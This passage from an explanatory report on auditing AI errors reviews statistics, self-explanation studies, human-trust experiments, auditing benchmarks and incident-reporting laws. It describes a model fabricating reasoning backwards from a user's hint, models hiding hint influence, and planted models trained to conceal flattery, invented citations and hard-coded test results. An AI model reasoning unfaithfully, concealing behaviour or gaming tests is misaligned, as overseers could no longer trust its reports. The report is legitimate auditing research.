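Testing several explanations also weakens the evidence for any that pass. If researchers test five explanations that are all artifacts, and each has an independent 0.2 chance of passing, at least one will pass with probability 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67. A report that mentions only the successful explanation makes the evidence look much stronger than it is, so auditors should ask how many others the researchers tried.

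The result also depends on the prior probability. If the auditor starts at 1 in 4 instead of 1 in 2, the same two independent passes raise the probability to only 0.71 instead of 0.88. The 0.88 applies only to the claim about the cause. If the auditor thinks a proposed algorithm has a 0.6 chance of being right once the cause is established, the probability that both are right is about 0.53.

For most explanation methods, nobody has measured how often true accounts and artifacts pass a check. Auditors can estimate the rate for artifacts by running the check on accounts they know to be false, such as ones built from randomly chosen components. Estimating the rate for true accounts is harder because it requires models whose mistakes have a known cause.

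### The model's own reasons as evidence

A model's explanation of itself is quick to obtain, but it can be completely wrong. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23423 by 5, and told it that the user had got 4 by hand. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. The true cosine is about 0.76.

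The attribution graph showed that the model worked backwards. The model used the 4 from the user's hint and the 5 it would multiply by next to get the intermediate value it needed, 0.8. Inhibiting the features for 4 and 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the written reasoning consistently led to the new one. On an easier problem, finding the square root of 0.64, the model calculated the root of 64 correctly whatever the user suggested.

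Lindsey and colleagues' evidence is strong because it combines a graph, interventions and predictions about new hints. However, they chose the prompts with a clear idea of what they would find, and their method can't show why the model attended to the hint.

Larger studies use hints without looking inside the model. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as the user's opinion, and select the cases where the hint changed the answer. They check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports earlier acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's own tests of 12 open-weight models, released up to early 2026, found rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rates also depend on who or what judges the reasoning, since three ways of classifying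 the same cases differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

When a model's stated reasons don't mention a hint, that is stronger evidence against the hint's influence for some models than for others. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a hint influenced an answer, and assumes that models never admit to an influence that wasn't there. If Seed-1.6-Flash doesn't mention the hint, the probability falls only to 38%, but for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale it falls to 9%. An admission from either model is much more informative, though it still doesn't show how the hint affected the answer.

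Which text the auditor sees also matters. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. An auditor who receives only the final answers will miss most of the acknowledgements.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model has privileged access to its own workings, meaning knowledge that an outsider can't have. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each to predict how edits to a prompt would change its own behaviour, and trained the other model on the same data. The other model predicted the changes just as well. These are small models, and earlier studies of privileged access have reached different conclusions, but the result suggests treating a model's account of itself like one from any well-informed observer, and testing it in the same way.

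A model's answer can follow logically from its reasoning and still be wrong. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models took a graduate economics exam with misleading information added to some questions. Accuracy fell sharply, but the final answer still followed from the written reasoning 84.6% of the time, compared with 85.9% without the misleading information. The paper concludes that detecting such errors requires a check from outside the response, such as a verified answer or an independent solver.

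A mistake in the written reasoning doesn't necessarily explain a wrong answer either. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) studies models trained to write out school maths in a form that a program can check. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning. Since invalid steps appear this often with right answers, an invalid step that appears with a wrong answer may not have caused it. An auditor can test whether it did by correcting the step and letting the model continue. The paper also cautions that invalid written reasoning doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model.

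### Do explanations make people trust wrong answers?

A convincing explanation may affect auditors more than it should. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) showed people a photo of a bird, a classifier's prediction and a visual explanation of it, and asked whether the prediction was right. With heat maps from GradCAM, a popular method, participants accepted 72.4% of the right predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones, so the maps did little to help them distinguish the two. But no group judged the predictions without explanations, so the study can't show that the maps increased trust.

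Three studies of language models did include comparison groups. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge factual claims with help from GPT-3.5 or Wikipedia. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with 308 people on difficult factual questions. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates answers to science and maths problems from a hard engineering entrance exam, with 25 people in each group. The table shows how often people reached the right judgement.

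| Study | What people saw | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Claim only, no AI answer | 49% | 61% |
| | AI answer with explanation | 35% | 87% |
| | AI arguments for and against | 56% | 73% |
| | Wikipedia passages | 54% | 79% |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* | AI answer only | 21.8% | 67.2% |
| | With explanation | 17.2% | 78.2% |
| | With sources | 31.8% | 73.4% |
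| | With both | 23.1% | 79.9% |
| Palod and colleagues | AI answer only | 45.8% | 60.4% |
| | With the model's reasoning | 46.0% | 75.0% |
| | With an argument for the answer | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| | With arguments for and against | 53.1% | 67.7% |

The comparison group in the first study saw no AI answer, so some of the fall from 49% to 35% may come from being told the wrong answer, with or without reasons. In the other two studies, everyone saw the AI's answer. When it was wrong, people who also saw an explanation did at most five points worse than people who saw the answer alone. When the answer already came with sources, adding an explanation lowered accuracy more, from 31.8% to 23.1%.

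Palod and colleagues conclude that showing a model's reasoning makes people accept its answers whether or not they are right, but their figures only partly support this. People who saw the reasoning accepted more of the right answers but about the same share of the wrong ones (54.0%, compared with 54.2% without it). Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so even the seven-point advantage of seeing both sides could be due to chance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also describes the wider research on explanations and reliance as conflicting. It is safer to conclude that explanations often make people agree with an AI more, and that one-sided explanations rarely help them catch its mistakes.

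People are also poor judges of which explanations reveal how a model works. In 83% of cases, participants in the study by Palod and colleagues found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written that argument afterwards. The figure for the AI's own reasoning was 56.5%. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) found a similar mismatch when 50 people reviewed correct solutions from GPT-5 and others with a single inserted error. Participants preferred solutions organised into plans or subproblems, but found errors more easily in plain step-by-step reasoning.

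Contradictions in an explanation can help people reject a wrong answer. In the 2025 experiment, people agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, but with 69.7% when it contradicted itself. But errors in an explanation can also lead people to reject a correct answer. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) studies classifiers that first identify readable concepts and then use them to choose a label. It reports that when participants couldn't correct the concepts, each wrongly identified one reduced the odds that they followed a correct prediction by 28%.

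All these experiments measure trust in a model's answers. An auditor usually knows the output was wrong and has to judge an explanation of the mistake, which nobody in these studies did. The nearest equivalent to arguments for and against an answer would be to ask a second team for the best rival explanation and compare the two explanations before accepting either.

### Which tools help auditors?

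Benchmarks of auditing tools mostly use models with planted faults, because researchers then know the right answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

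With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the target. Tools that read or changed internal activity helped on some models. Where the researchers had planted the behaviour through documents and used the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

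One internal tool lowered the success rate to 22.3%. It pushed the model's activity in a direction associated with honesty, but the altered models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the investigator followed these false leads. An auditor who believed such a confession would be relying on an error caused by the tool.

Useful evidence didn't always lead to the right conclusion either. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder revealed features about competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, and a human auditor might make the same mistake.

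Results also vary with the fault. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), three internal tools all helped an AI auditor identify planted racial bias in models for clinical use, but for age bias, changing the model's internal activity lowered the auditor's success by 0.21.

These tests are about finding a hidden behaviour, whereas Karvonen and colleagues came closer to testing explanations of particular outputs. They used unexpected behaviour that nobody had planted, including Gemma's mistake about randomNum. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. It could also consult one of three tools that describe internal activity, including a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions for Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-8B. They didn't improve predictions by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either.

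The researchers suggest that the contrast with planted faults arises because training a model to hide something often leaves traces of a topic that appears nowhere in the prompt, so the topic stands out. The cause of a natural mistake is usually in the prompt already. The tools' explanations tended to include both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. One tool's explanations included an explicit causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

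The test excluded patching and other interventions, because they would come close to running the experiment that the predictor was supposed to forecast. It also used only behaviours that an edit to the prompt could explain. It is therefore evidence against relying on descriptions of internal activity alone, but it provides little evidence about the interventions in the five checks above.

### What the law asks, and by when

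Laws on AI incidents give developers much less time than a full explanation may take. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days. The Paypers' November 2026 article on the New York law lists both deadlines. Most wrong outputs, such as a misread function, would not be critical safety incidents under either law.

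The California law requires developers to report the date of an incident, the reasons it qualifies as critical, a short description, and whether it involved a model in internal use, but not why the model behaved as it did. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, does call for a root cause analysis that covers the factors behind the model's outputs. None of these rules specifies what evidence a causal explanation needs. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers starting in 2028, according to a July 2026 note by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

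A developer could run many investigations like the one into randomNum within 72 hours, since each takes 5 to 15 experiments and costs about one or two dollars in computing. Attribution graphs take longer. When Anthropic announced the work by Lindsey and colleagues in 2025, it estimated that understanding the circuits for even a short prompt took a few hours of human effort. That estimate doesn't include building the replacement model.

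Long incidents are much harder to explain. AISI did not publish its replays of the July 2026 incident until October, and even those left the model's internal workings unexplained.

A developer with a 72-hour deadline could still report which edits to the prompt removed the behaviour, how many explanations it had tried, and which of the five checks it had not yet run. It could leave claims about the algorithm, or about how the model will behave elsewhere, for a later update.
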